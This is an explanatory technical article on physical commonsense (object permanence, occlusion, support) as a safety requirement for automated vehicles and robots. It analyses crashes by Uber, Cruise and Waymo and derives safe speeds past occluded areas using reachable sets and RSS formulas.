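# Physical commonsense as a safety requirement for automated vehicles and robots

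## What physical commonsense means for a car or a robot

Physical commonsense is working knowledge of how objects behave: they persist when unseen, block views, hold each other up and cannot pass through one another. People use it constantly and rarely notice. A driver who watches a child walk behind a parked van expects the child to come out at the other end. Someone clearing a table takes the cup off the plates before moving the plates. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, within stated limits, without a human driver. It needs some equivalent of this knowledge, as does a robot that handles objects near people, but engineers cannot assume that either machine has it. A camera records only the surfaces in its line of sight, and anything else about the scene has to come from memory, inference or a rule that somebody wrote.

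### Four relations between objects

Occlusion occurs when something blocks a sensor's view of an object or a space. A delivery van parked just before a crossing occludes the kerb where people wait. In a kitchen, a cereal box occludes the glass behind it, and a gripper that reaches past the box may knock the glass over. The space behind the van may be occupied even if the sensor detects nothing there.

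Object permanence means continuing to represent an object after it goes out of sight. *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020) gives a road example in which a car ahead signals right while a cyclist rides at its front right-hand side. The car turns and hides the cyclist, who reappears a moment later. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tests manipulation with a simulation of two upside-down mugs hanging above a surface, with a ball under one of them. The mugs drop, hiding the ball, and the robot has to lift the mug covering it. In both cases the system has already seen the object and has to keep track of it, whereas occlusion alone leaves open whether anything is there.

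A support relation exists when one object rests on another and would fall or shift if the lower one moved. A robot that pulls a tray from under a pot of soup has ignored this relation. Examples are less common in driving, but a mattress on the roof of the car ahead stays there only while friction and a strap hold it, and it can slide onto the road if that car brakes hard.

Containment means that one object sits inside another, moves with it, and can leave only through an opening. A person in a parked car, for example, can enter the traffic lane only through a door. Knives in a kitchen drawer move with the drawer, so a robot that tips the drawer also tips the knives.

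### The infant research behind the categories

These categories come from developmental psychology. Jean Piaget concluded that infants start to treat hidden objects as permanent at about nine months, when they will lift a cloth to get at a toy beneath it. Critics replied that a younger infant might know where the toy is but be unable to coordinate lifting the cloth with reaching for the toy. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, therefore measured looking instead of reaching. They showed 21 infants a screen that swung through 180 degrees like a drawbridge until the infants lost interest, and then placed a box in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to swing through the hidden box than when it stopped against it. Baillargeon (2004), in *Infants' Physical World*, reported that infants detect some such violations at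 two and a half months, and that they learn each category separately. They take account of an object's height at about 3.5 months when it goes behind something, at 7.5 months when it goes into a container, and at 12 months when a cover comes down over it. *Infants' Understanding of the Physical World*, a summary from her laboratory at the University of Illinois, gives the ages for support. At three months, infants seem to expect any contact with a platform to hold a box up. By 6.5 months they expect that half the base must rest on the platform, and at about 12.5 months they start to take account of the box's shape.

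Psychologists still dispute how early this knowledge appears. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants and found that infants look longer at unexpected events, but only by 0.29 of a standard deviation, with mixed evidence of publication bias. Measurements of pupil size, which increases with surprise, suggest a later age. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* (Pätzold and Liszkowski, 2020) found the response at 18 months but not at 10, and *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (Michel, Langeloh and colleagues, 2025) found no clear response in 21 infants aged nine to ten months. Engineers can use the categories without resolving this dispute, because the categories describe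 how objects behave regardless of what infants understand. That infants learn different physical relations at different ages also suggests, though only by analogy, that competence at one relation is weak evidence of competence at another, so a system that tracks hidden pedestrians well may not track what is holding up a plate.

### Three system designs, and where each can lose a fact

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical, modular driving system as a sequence of separate stages. Detection finds and classifies objects in the current sensor data. Tracking links detections over time into tracks. A track is the system's record of one object, with its estimated position, speed and type. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. Planning then chooses a path and a speed.

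When a child walks behind a van and out of sight, the detection stage correctly returns nothing for her. The tracking stage can keep her track, or delete it after a set number of frames without a matching detection. If it deletes the track, the prediction stage can't forecast her movement and the planner won't account for her. The planner can also make a separate error by treating the unseen space behind the van as free road. An advantage of this design is that an engineer can inspect the data passed between stages and find where the child was lost.

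An end-to-end driving model is a neural network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) explains that some designs omit the perception and prediction steps and map an image, vehicle measurements and a high-level command directly to an action, while others also learn side tasks such as detecting objects or predicting which areas will be occupied. Either kind of model can keep representing the hidden child only if the network carries information from one moment to the next, and even then engineers cannot identify her in the network as they could identify a track. Waslander (2026), in *BeyondSight*, argues that most end-to-end systems represent road users only on the basis of current observation, so somebody who stays hidden for long gradually drops out of prediction and planning. If a model has a side task that predicts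 occupied areas, engineers can check whether the child appears in its output, although the planned path may still not reflect that output.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Developers now apply the idea to cars too. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes single models, which go from sensors and language to actions, from dual systems, in which a vision-language model gives high-level guidance and a specialised module handles the driving that requires fast reactions. In a dual system, facts can be lost when the guidance is passed to the driving module. For example, the guidance "proceed with caution" leaves out the child's position and speed.

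Robot arms can have a more basic problem, which is a lack of memory. Guru and colleagues found no openly released end-to-end generalist model with any memory that would run in their setting without further training. A robot without memory acts only on the current image, so it can't tell which of two mugs has the ball once the ball is out of sight.

### Learned patterns and physical constraints in unfamiliar scenes

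Developers build an ADS for an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is designed to operate. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested on and the conditions in which it is used. Leaving the ODD usually brings a shift, but a shift can also happen inside it. For example, when a food truck parks on a corner for the first time and a queue forms on its far side, the scene may differ from those used in training and testing but still fall within an ODD of "city streets, daylight, up to 50 km/h".

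Cars and robots are likely to have trouble with hidden objects because people mostly label what the sensors picked up in the training data. Waslander extended nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, to provide training signals for road users that the sensors could not observe. Robot data have a similar gap. Guru and colleagues sampled 396 episodes from DROID, the dataset used to train all the robot models they tested, and found four or more objects close to the target in fewer than one in five. The instructions almost never referred to a hidden target. They hypothesize that the data, more than the design of the networks, explain most of the failures they saw.

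A network trained mainly on visible objects learns whatever cues correlated with good driving in its training data. Suppose that people in the training city stepped out from behind vehicles mostly at marked crossings. The network may then have learned to slow down for the markings. If so, it may not slow down on an unmarked street where a child is hidden behind a van.

A physical constraint works differently. Suppose the car last saw the child at position *x*₀, at the back of a van six metres long, and suppose she cannot run faster than 4 metres per second. After *t* seconds her position *x* satisfies

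|*x* − *x*₀| ≤ 4*t*.

The points that satisfy this form the child's reachable set. An object's reachable set is all the positions it could occupy by a given time under stated limits on its speed and acceleration. After one second, the child is within four metres of where she disappeared. If the sensors cover all of that area except the strip behind the van, and she is not in the part they cover, then she is in the strip. This reasoning doesn't require a training example with this van, this street or a child in this coat.

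The constraint depends on premises that distribution shift can make false. The system must have detected the child and located the van correctly. The formula also assumes a maximum speed for people, which a child on an electric scooter can exceed. Even when these premises hold, the constraint gives only the places where the child might be. It gives little information about when she will step out, and a learned prediction may still be the better guide to that. The system therefore still depends on its learned parts, but the constraint reduces how much they have to get right in a scene that nobody anticipated.

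### Requirements on representation and on behaviour

A developer can write two kinds of requirement to cover the child. The first specifies what the system represents: after tracking a pedestrian who goes out of sight, the system shall keep its track of her until its sensors have viewed every place she could have reached. The second specifies how the system behaves: while a pedestrian may be behind a parked vehicle, the system shall drive at a speed from which it can stop if she steps out. An assessor checks the representation by inspecting data inside the system, and the behaviour by running a test with a dummy on a test track or the equivalent in simulation.

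A system can meet either requirement and fail the other. A planner may ignore a track that the tracker has kept, and a car that drives slowly past every parked vehicle would meet the behavioural requirement without remembering anyone. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) turns the infant experiments into a test for machines. The test shows a system matched videos of possible and impossible events, such as an object that vanishes while a screen hides it, and checks whether the system rates the possible ones as more plausible. The paper cautions that a good score does not measure how well the system can use what it has learned. Poor behaviour, in turn, does not prove that a system lacks the relevant knowledge. When Guru and colleagues gave a robot arm a memory for the mug task, it succeeded in 28% of trials, compared with 17% for choosing at random. Perfect knowledge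 of the right mug would only have doubled the random score, so most of the failures must have come from grasping.

*Automated Driving Isn't Magic and Shouldn't Be Treated as Such* (Abuelsamid, 2024), written for the consultancy Guidehouse Insights, argues that neural networks do not understand what they process, so developers must add deterministic rules. One such rule would replicate object permanence by continuing to track targets when they are out of view. Abuelsamid's main example is the October 2023 crash in San Francisco involving a Cruise robotaxi, whose software he believes had no object permanence. This is his inference, not an investigator's finding. Suchan and colleagues built a research program that applies logical rules about persistence and continuity to the output of a neural detector. When detections of a cyclist stop, the program can infer that a turning car is hiding the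 cyclist. People who have to explain a crash or settle an insurance claim can also use that inference afterwards.

Others hold that only measured behaviour matters and that developers should decide how the system works internally. The engineering argument for this view starts from *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), which notes that a perception module may be optimised for detection scores only weakly related to planning, whereas an end-to-end system is organised around the resulting driving. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that some end-to-end systems have no explicit perception tasks and aim to plan robustly without complete perception outputs. A rule requiring object tracks would exclude these systems however well they drove. Neither survey calls internal representation irrelevant to safety, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*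 lists runtime safety assurance among the field's open problems.

The disagreement is about how much a finite set of tests can establish about scenes outside it. Behaviour is the stronger candidate for the binding requirement, because the car's movement injures people. But no test programme can include every scene. If engineers can demonstrate that a system keeps hidden people in its model and that its planner accounts for them, they have a reason to expect safe behaviour in places they never tested. If they cannot inspect the design, they have to rely on behavioural tests alone.

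### Task failure and hazard

A robot can cause harm even when it completes its task, for example by dropping a pan on someone before putting it on the right shelf. Harm is injury or damage, which is different from failing at a task, such as finding a cup. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a heavy pan held in a loose grip above somebody's hand.

Robot benchmarks mostly count task failures rather than harm. In one task that Guru and colleagues designed, the simulator piles objects on top of the target, and a run succeeds when the gripper is touching the target and has lifted it. A robot can still succeed if it knocks the whole pile to the floor, even if the pile is made up of kitchen knives. A robot that stops and does nothing fails, although it harms no one. Another of their tasks comes closer to measuring danger because the robot must pick up a hot pan by the handle.

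The same distinction applies on the road. A car that waits beside a van for a child who has already gone indoors loses a few seconds, but one that passes the van at full speed endangers anyone who might be there, even if it meets no one. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example in a motorway lane. The danger of losing track of a physical fact depends on who is nearby and on what is moving, how fast and how heavy. A safety analysis therefore has to start with the people who could get hurt and work back to the fact that the system lost.

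## Learning from crashes in which the system misread the physical scene

Investigators can test whether a misread scene caused the harm in a crash by asking whether the harm would have been avoided if the software had represented the scene correctly and nothing else had changed. They can also ask whether harder braking, a better sensor or an attentive supervisor would have prevented the harm despite the mistake. The answer to both questions can be yes, because several protections often fail in the same crash.

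The public accounts of these crashes come from sources with different interests: federal investigators, who are independent of the companies, and the companies themselves, which write their own account of the defect for the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), when they recall vehicles. For a robotaxi fleet, a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive, and the cars seldom go back to a workshop.

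### Tempe, 2018: a new object at every change of label

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph (20 metres per second), with a human operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

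Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and nothing blocked the view of her after that. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it reclassified her, it changed its forecast of her movement.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
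| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Two design rules explain most of this. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. The software also assigned each class a typical goal, so it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software assumed it would stay where it was. Even if the software had labelled the woman correctly, it would not have given her a goal of crossing, because it did not assign that goal to people away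 from a crosswalk. But if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it could have predicted a crossing from her measured speed and direction.

The software needed to treat the woman as the same object when its classification of her changed. This is simpler than object permanence in the strict sense, because she stayed in view. Her successive positions showed her moving from left to right across the road, whatever label the software gave her.

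A correct forecast 3.9 seconds before impact would have left plenty of room to stop. The car was then 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact. Uber had limited the car's braking to 7 m/s² and its jerk, the rate at which braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so the car would have needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. In that time it would have covered about 26 metres and slowed from 20 to 15 m/s. It would then have needed another 15² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres to stop, or about 42 metres in total.

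The software calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Uber was concerned about false alarms, so it had designed the system to withhold braking for one second in an emergency, without alerting the operator, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The system was also designed not to brake hard to reduce the force of a crash if braking within its limits could no longer prevent it. After the one-second delay, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

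With the old limit on jerk, removing the one-second wait alone would have lowered the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which would have lowered the impact speed to about 24 mph with the same maximum braking. These rough calculations use the NTSB's figures and ignore any delay in the brakes.

Volvo's own emergency braking might well have saved the woman even with the forecasting error. Uber switched that system off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked, assuming perfect sensors. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 variations, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Thatcham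 Research, a British test organisation, then repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator could also have prevented the crash by braking fully about two seconds before impact. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It did not include the tracking fault in its statement of probable cause, but found separately that Uber had not managed the risk from that fault.

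Uber afterwards changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and added crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians. It also removed the one-second wait, allowed hard braking to soften a crash, left Volvo's system switched on and put two people in each test car. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That result doesn't show how much the tracking change would have helped alone, because the newer software also labelled her correctly. A better test of the change would have combined the new tracking with the old, wrong labels.

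Uber could have looked for this fault before anyone was hurt. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally saw people crossing outside crosswalks.

### San Francisco, 2023: a person under the car

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too. It stopped, then drove on with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (six metres), according to Luu's notes on the investigation. She survived with serious injuries.

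Koopman (2024) analysed the crash using two reports that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote 109 pages, mostly about who at Cruise knew what and what they told regulators. The engineering consultancy Exponent covered the technical causes in 86 pages, which Cruise published with redactions. Neither firm was independent in the way the NTSB was in Tempe. The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

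Exponent found that the robotaxi accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car until those two collided, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. When the robotaxi then hit her, its software classified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi pulled over towards the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from Exponent's analysis: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the robotaxi that had hit her, and got the robotaxi's own position wrong.

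Better physical reasoning would probably not have prevented the robotaxi from hitting the woman, because the other car threw her into its path. But it could have kept the robotaxi from dragging her. The software had tracked her until just before she disappeared. A person cannot vanish or pass through a car, so if she was in front of the car at impact and the sensors then could not find her anywhere around it, she might be underneath. That possibility is a reason to stay still even when no sensor detects her.

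Abuelsamid's view that Cruise's software lacked object permanence fits the first of the three errors Exponent identified but doesn't explain the other two. Cruise could have prevented the dragging with a simpler rule that after any contact with a person, the car must stay stopped until a human has checked. The software would only have needed to detect that the car had hit somebody. Cars pull over because stopping in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but after a collision with a pedestrian, moving is much more dangerous.

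Cruise stated that the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. One reason the department gave was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Several senior executives left as a result, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24%.

### Phoenix, 2023: a pickup that did not travel in the direction it faced

Two robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. Nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed under the federal defect-reporting rule, a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, so the pickup's steerable front wheels were at the rear. Those wheels were turned to one side, and the pickup travelled at an angle to the tow truck. The tow truck was driving straight along a shared centre turn lane,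 while part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and touched the pickup at a low relative speed. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo car also hit the pickup in the same way.

Waymo (2024) attributed the contacts to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led its software to predict the pickup's movement incorrectly. The recall report has no entry under the cause of the defect, so outsiders cannot tell how the prediction went wrong. A simple model shows one way it could have happened. Most vehicles move in the direction they face, and prediction software can use that fact. If a vehicle moves at speed *v* and faces an angle *θ* away from the lane, such a model predicts that after *t* seconds it will have moved sideways by

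*s* = *v* *t* sin *θ*.

At 10 metres per second and an angle of 10 degrees, *s* reaches 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane, after two seconds. The tow truck controlled the pickup's path, but the software would forecast that the pickup was about to leave the lane, and the planner could then treat the space as free.

The software did not account for one vehicle being attached to another and moving with it. Of the three crashes so far, this one gives the strongest case for blaming the representation, because Waymo reported that its software predicted the pickup's movement incorrectly and mentioned no fault in the sensors or brakes. A cautious planning rule would probably have prevented the crash too. The closing speed was low, so each car should have been able to avoid the pickup by keeping a safe distance from its measured position, regardless of the forecast.

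Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January. It described the towing arrangement as exceptionally rare, but cars that share software share its errors, so every Waymo car that came up behind the tow truck while it towed the pickup at that angle was at risk.

### A police officer hidden by cross-traffic

On 8 May 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which describes the company's recall filing of November 2026. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, adds that, according to Waymo, the software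 had not fully maintained the officer's command while the officer was out of view.

This is close to a textbook failure of object permanence. The officer was still there, and the order to stop remained in force until the officer changed it. The software needed to keep its track of the officer and store the last signal with it. The car would then have stayed at the line and avoided this collision. Better sensors might have detected the other vehicle sooner, but they would not have shown that the car had no permission to go. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

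The same crash probably appears in a report that Waymo sent to NHTSA in May, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces. The month and sequence of events match, though the public version omits the day. The report describes an 8 mph collision in Austin, Texas, with no reported injuries. According to the report, Waymo's car stopped, then proceeded after the cross-traffic had cleared, and an officer directed the other car into the intersection. Waymo did not mention that an officer had told its own car to stop, or that traffic had then hidden the officer. Someone with only the May report could easily have classified the crash as an ordinary failure to give way. Researchers who count physical-commonsense failures from short crash reports are likely to miss cases because the reports can omit such details.

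### Flood water and closed lanes

A car can also misjudge the ground it is about to drive on. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, met flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". WSOC-TV's *Recall alert* (2026), citing local newspaper coverage, reports that Salado Creek swept the car away. Crews recovered it four days later. High water in the city had caught another empty Waymo on 4 April.

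Slowing down helps when the hazard is a pedestrian, but it does little against deep water. A car floats once it displaces its own weight of water. A 2.2-tonne car with an underside of nine square metres must displace 2.2 cubic metres, which happens when the water is about 25 centimetres above its floor. This calculation does not depend on speed. Driving slowly helps only if the car uses the extra time to stop before the water gets that deep.

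The sensors had detected the flood, so detection was not the main problem. The water hid the road beneath it, and the car drove in without reliably determining the depth. Software that estimated the depth correctly and acted on the estimate could have prevented the loss. A rule against entering water of unknown depth could also have prevented it, and would require less complex software. Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Its interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads with a higher risk of flooding. This reduces exposure to floods but does not change what a car does when it encounters one. On 6 May the company was still developing a permanent remedy.

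Wet concrete and open excavations pose a similar problem, because the car has to judge whether the ground ahead will support it. Roadworks can contain both, but Waymo did not report any car driving onto wet concrete or into an excavation in its construction-zone recall of June 2026 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*). The recall covers 13 events on freeways. In six, in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. In the other seven, all in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo reported that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

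Knowledge of solid objects would not have prevented these events. A car fits through the gap between two cones, and a system that models only shapes and collisions has no basis for staying out unless it also recognizes what the cones mean. Accurate maps would have been enough to keep the cars away from planned closures, even if their software could not interpret the signs. The school-bus recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, likewise concerned a traffic rule, not the road surface.

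A car that correctly interprets a road closure can avoid a bad surface it has not detected. From a distance, the near edge of an open trench hides much of the trench from a low camera, so the cones may be the earliest usable evidence that the road ahead is missing. A developer who treats closures only as a matter of traffic law could therefore overlook part of the physical hazard.

Waymo updated its software in June to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down inside them, and its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. But the problem recurred, and AutoSpies counts eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California then barred Waymo from its freeways. A spokesman for the state's motor vehicle department, quoted in TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo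 per 4.488 robotaxi*, described the repeated entries into zones with workers and equipment as an imminent danger to public safety. Waymo stopped freeway trips across the United States and issued a new recall, with the final remedy still in development. The June update had not solved the general problem, although the published accounts do not establish whether the autumn incidents had the same software causes.

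### Robots that drop or topple loads

All the cases above involved road vehicles, so they can't show how often or why robots drop or topple loads. The road cases are public largely because US companies must report defects and certain crashes to NHTSA, and because the NTSB publishes its investigations.

The same method would apply to a robot. Suppose a warehouse arm pulls a box from the lower part of a stack, and the box above falls on a worker's foot. If the software had no record that the upper box was resting on the lower one, including that information might have prevented the fall. But the software may have represented the stack correctly, and the gripper may have snagged the upper box, or slipped and jolted the stack. In all three cases, a sensor that stopped the arm whenever someone came near would have protected the worker, provided it stopped the arm before the pull began.

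To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need the camera images from before the grasp, the software's estimate of what was resting on what, the commanded and measured gripper forces, and the worker's position. A report that recorded only a dropped load and an injured foot would leave the cause unknown, and the developer might improve the software's model of the stack when the fault was in the grip.

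## Setting a safe speed past places the sensors cannot see

When a car passes a parked van, there may be a person behind it whom the sensors cannot see. The engineer has to set the car's speed low enough that it can stop if somebody comes out.

### The stopping condition

Let *v* be the car's speed and *d* the distance from its front bumper to the nearest point where a hidden person could enter its path. Let *t* be the delay between the moment the person becomes visible and the moment the brakes take hold, and *a* the rate at which the car then slows. During the delay the car covers *v* *t*. Braking takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*a*). The car stops in time if

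*v* *t* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*.

Solving for *v* gives the highest speed that meets the condition:

*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*a**d*) − *a* *t*.

With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², the limit Uber had set for its test car in Tempe, a car may travel at up to 10.5 m/s (38 km/h) if it has ten metres of clear road, and 7.1 m/s (about 25 km/h) if it has five. Halving the distance lowers the speed by only about a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If a wet road allows braking of only 4 m/s², the ten-metre limit drops to 29 km/h.

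### Reachable-set planning

The difficult quantity is *d*, because it depends on somebody the sensors have not detected. Reachable-set planning calculates *d* from the geometry of the scene and a few limits on how people and vehicles move. The software repeats the calculation many times a second.

To set a safe speed, the system first marks the area its sensors cannot see. It draws lines outwards from each sensor until they meet an object or reach the limit of the sensor's range, and counts everything beyond as unseen. A map then shows which unseen places matter, such as a side road or the gap between two parked cars.

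The software next places a possible road user at the edge of the unseen area, where they could reach the car's path soonest. The sensors cannot measure a hidden vehicle's speed, so the software accounts for every speed from zero to an upper limit.

It then works out that road user's reachable set. In *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas*, Wang, Burger and Stiller assume that hidden vehicles stay in their lane, never reverse, never exceed 13 m/s, accelerate at no more than 3 m/s² and brake at no more than 4 m/s². Under these assumptions, a vehicle doing 10 m/s will be between 8 and 11.5 metres further along the lane after one second. If its speed is unknown, it could be anywhere from 0 to 13 metres along.

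Finally, the planner looks for a path that avoids the reachable set. Wang and colleagues' planner tries 71 rates of braking or acceleration, discards any that would bring the car into the set within 3.5 seconds, and picks the remaining one that best balances comfort and progress. Braking at 4 m/s² from 10 m/s takes 2.5 seconds, so a complete stop always fits within the period the planner checks. As long as the planner keeps a stop that avoids the set available at every step, and the assumptions hold, the car will not hit a hidden vehicle.

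A child behind a van needs one more piece of geometry. As the car draws level with the van, *d* shrinks to zero, and the stopping condition alone would bring the car to a halt beside every parked vehicle. But the child is not in the car's path yet. Suppose she is *w* metres to the side of it and runs at *u* metres per second, so that she reaches it after *w*/*u* seconds. If the car is far away when she appears, it can stop. If it is very close, its front can pass before she gets there. In between there may be distances from which it can do neither. That gap closes only if the stopping distance is no longer than the distance the car covers in *w*/*u* seconds:

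*v* *t* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *v* *w*/*u*, which gives *v* ≤ 2*a*(*w*/*u* − *t*).

With the same brakes and delay, and a child who runs at 3 m/s, the limits are as follows.

| Sideways clearance | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 7 km/h |
| 1.5 m | 15 km/h |
| 2 m | 24 km/h |
| 2.5 m | 32 km/h |

Each extra half metre of clearance raises the safe speed by about 8 km/h, so a car that can move away from the parked vehicles has less need to slow down. The rule does not cover a child who runs into the side of the car.

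### The assumptions in RSS and IEEE 2846

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formulas for careful driving that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. Software can use them to check another program's driving decisions and override the unsafe ones. *Handling residual risk in traffic situations with occluded road users* (Gassmann, Dey and colleagues, 2022) explains the RSS rule for areas with limited visibility. The car must allow for a road user at any hidden position, moving at any reasonably foreseeable speed, but may assume that road user will behave appropriately. For example, it need not plan for a vehicle that swerves out from behind a parked bus at extreme speed.

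The team at Intel Labs built this rule into a driving simulator. Their software divides each lane into visible and hidden stretches. At the borders between them, it places virtual vehicles pointing along the lane, with speeds from zero up to a maximum such as the speed limit. It then applies the ordinary RSS formulas to these vehicles as if the sensors had detected them.

For a car following another vehicle, RSS requires a gap of at least

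*v* *t* + ½*k* *t*² + (*v* + *k* *t*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*).

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *t* its response time, *k* the most it might accelerate during that time, and *b* the braking it can reliably achieve afterwards. The vehicle ahead travels at speed *u* and may brake as hard as *c*. If the vehicle ahead is stationary and *k* is zero, the formula reduces to the stopping condition.

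Gassmann and colleagues compared three sets of values. The last column applies the formula to a car doing 10 m/s behind a hidden, stationary vehicle.

| Settings | Response time *t* | Acceleration *k* | Braking *b* | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese standard | 0.2 s | 1.8 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² | 16.9 m |
| Assertive | 0.1 s | 1.8 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² | 9.6 m |
| Very assertive | 0.1 s | 0 | 10.5 m/s² | 5.8 m |

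All three comply with the same formula, but one requires almost three times the gap of another. Ordinary tyres can seldom deliver the braking in the last row even on a dry road, so a developer who chose it would be basing the proof of safety on braking that the car could seldom achieve. An assessor therefore learns very little from a statement that a car "complies with RSS" unless it also gives the assumed values.

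According to Gassmann and colleagues, the IEEE 2846 standard defines the minimum assumptions that a safety model must consider about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour. The developer still has to decide how fast a hidden vehicle might be moving, whether it might be standing still, how hard each vehicle can brake, and whether to allow for a driver going the wrong way.

One of these choices, the assumed minimum speed of a vehicle just out of view, matters a great deal on a motorway bend. Using highD, a dataset of recorded motorway traffic, Gassmann and colleagues estimated this minimum as 87 km/h at 99.73% confidence, 68 km/h at 99.99% and 20 km/h at 99.9999%. A car that can see 50 metres ahead and brakes at 3.6 m/s² after 0.2 seconds can shed about 66 km/h before it reaches a vehicle that holds its speed. Under the three estimates, it could therefore drive at 153, 134 or 86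 km/h. If the hidden vehicle might have broken down and stopped, the limit falls to 66 km/h.

The virtual vehicles also follow lanes, so they do not represent a child who crosses between two stopped cars. The developer has to add hidden pedestrians separately and choose where they may appear and how fast they may run.

### Ruling out hidden vehicles with earlier views

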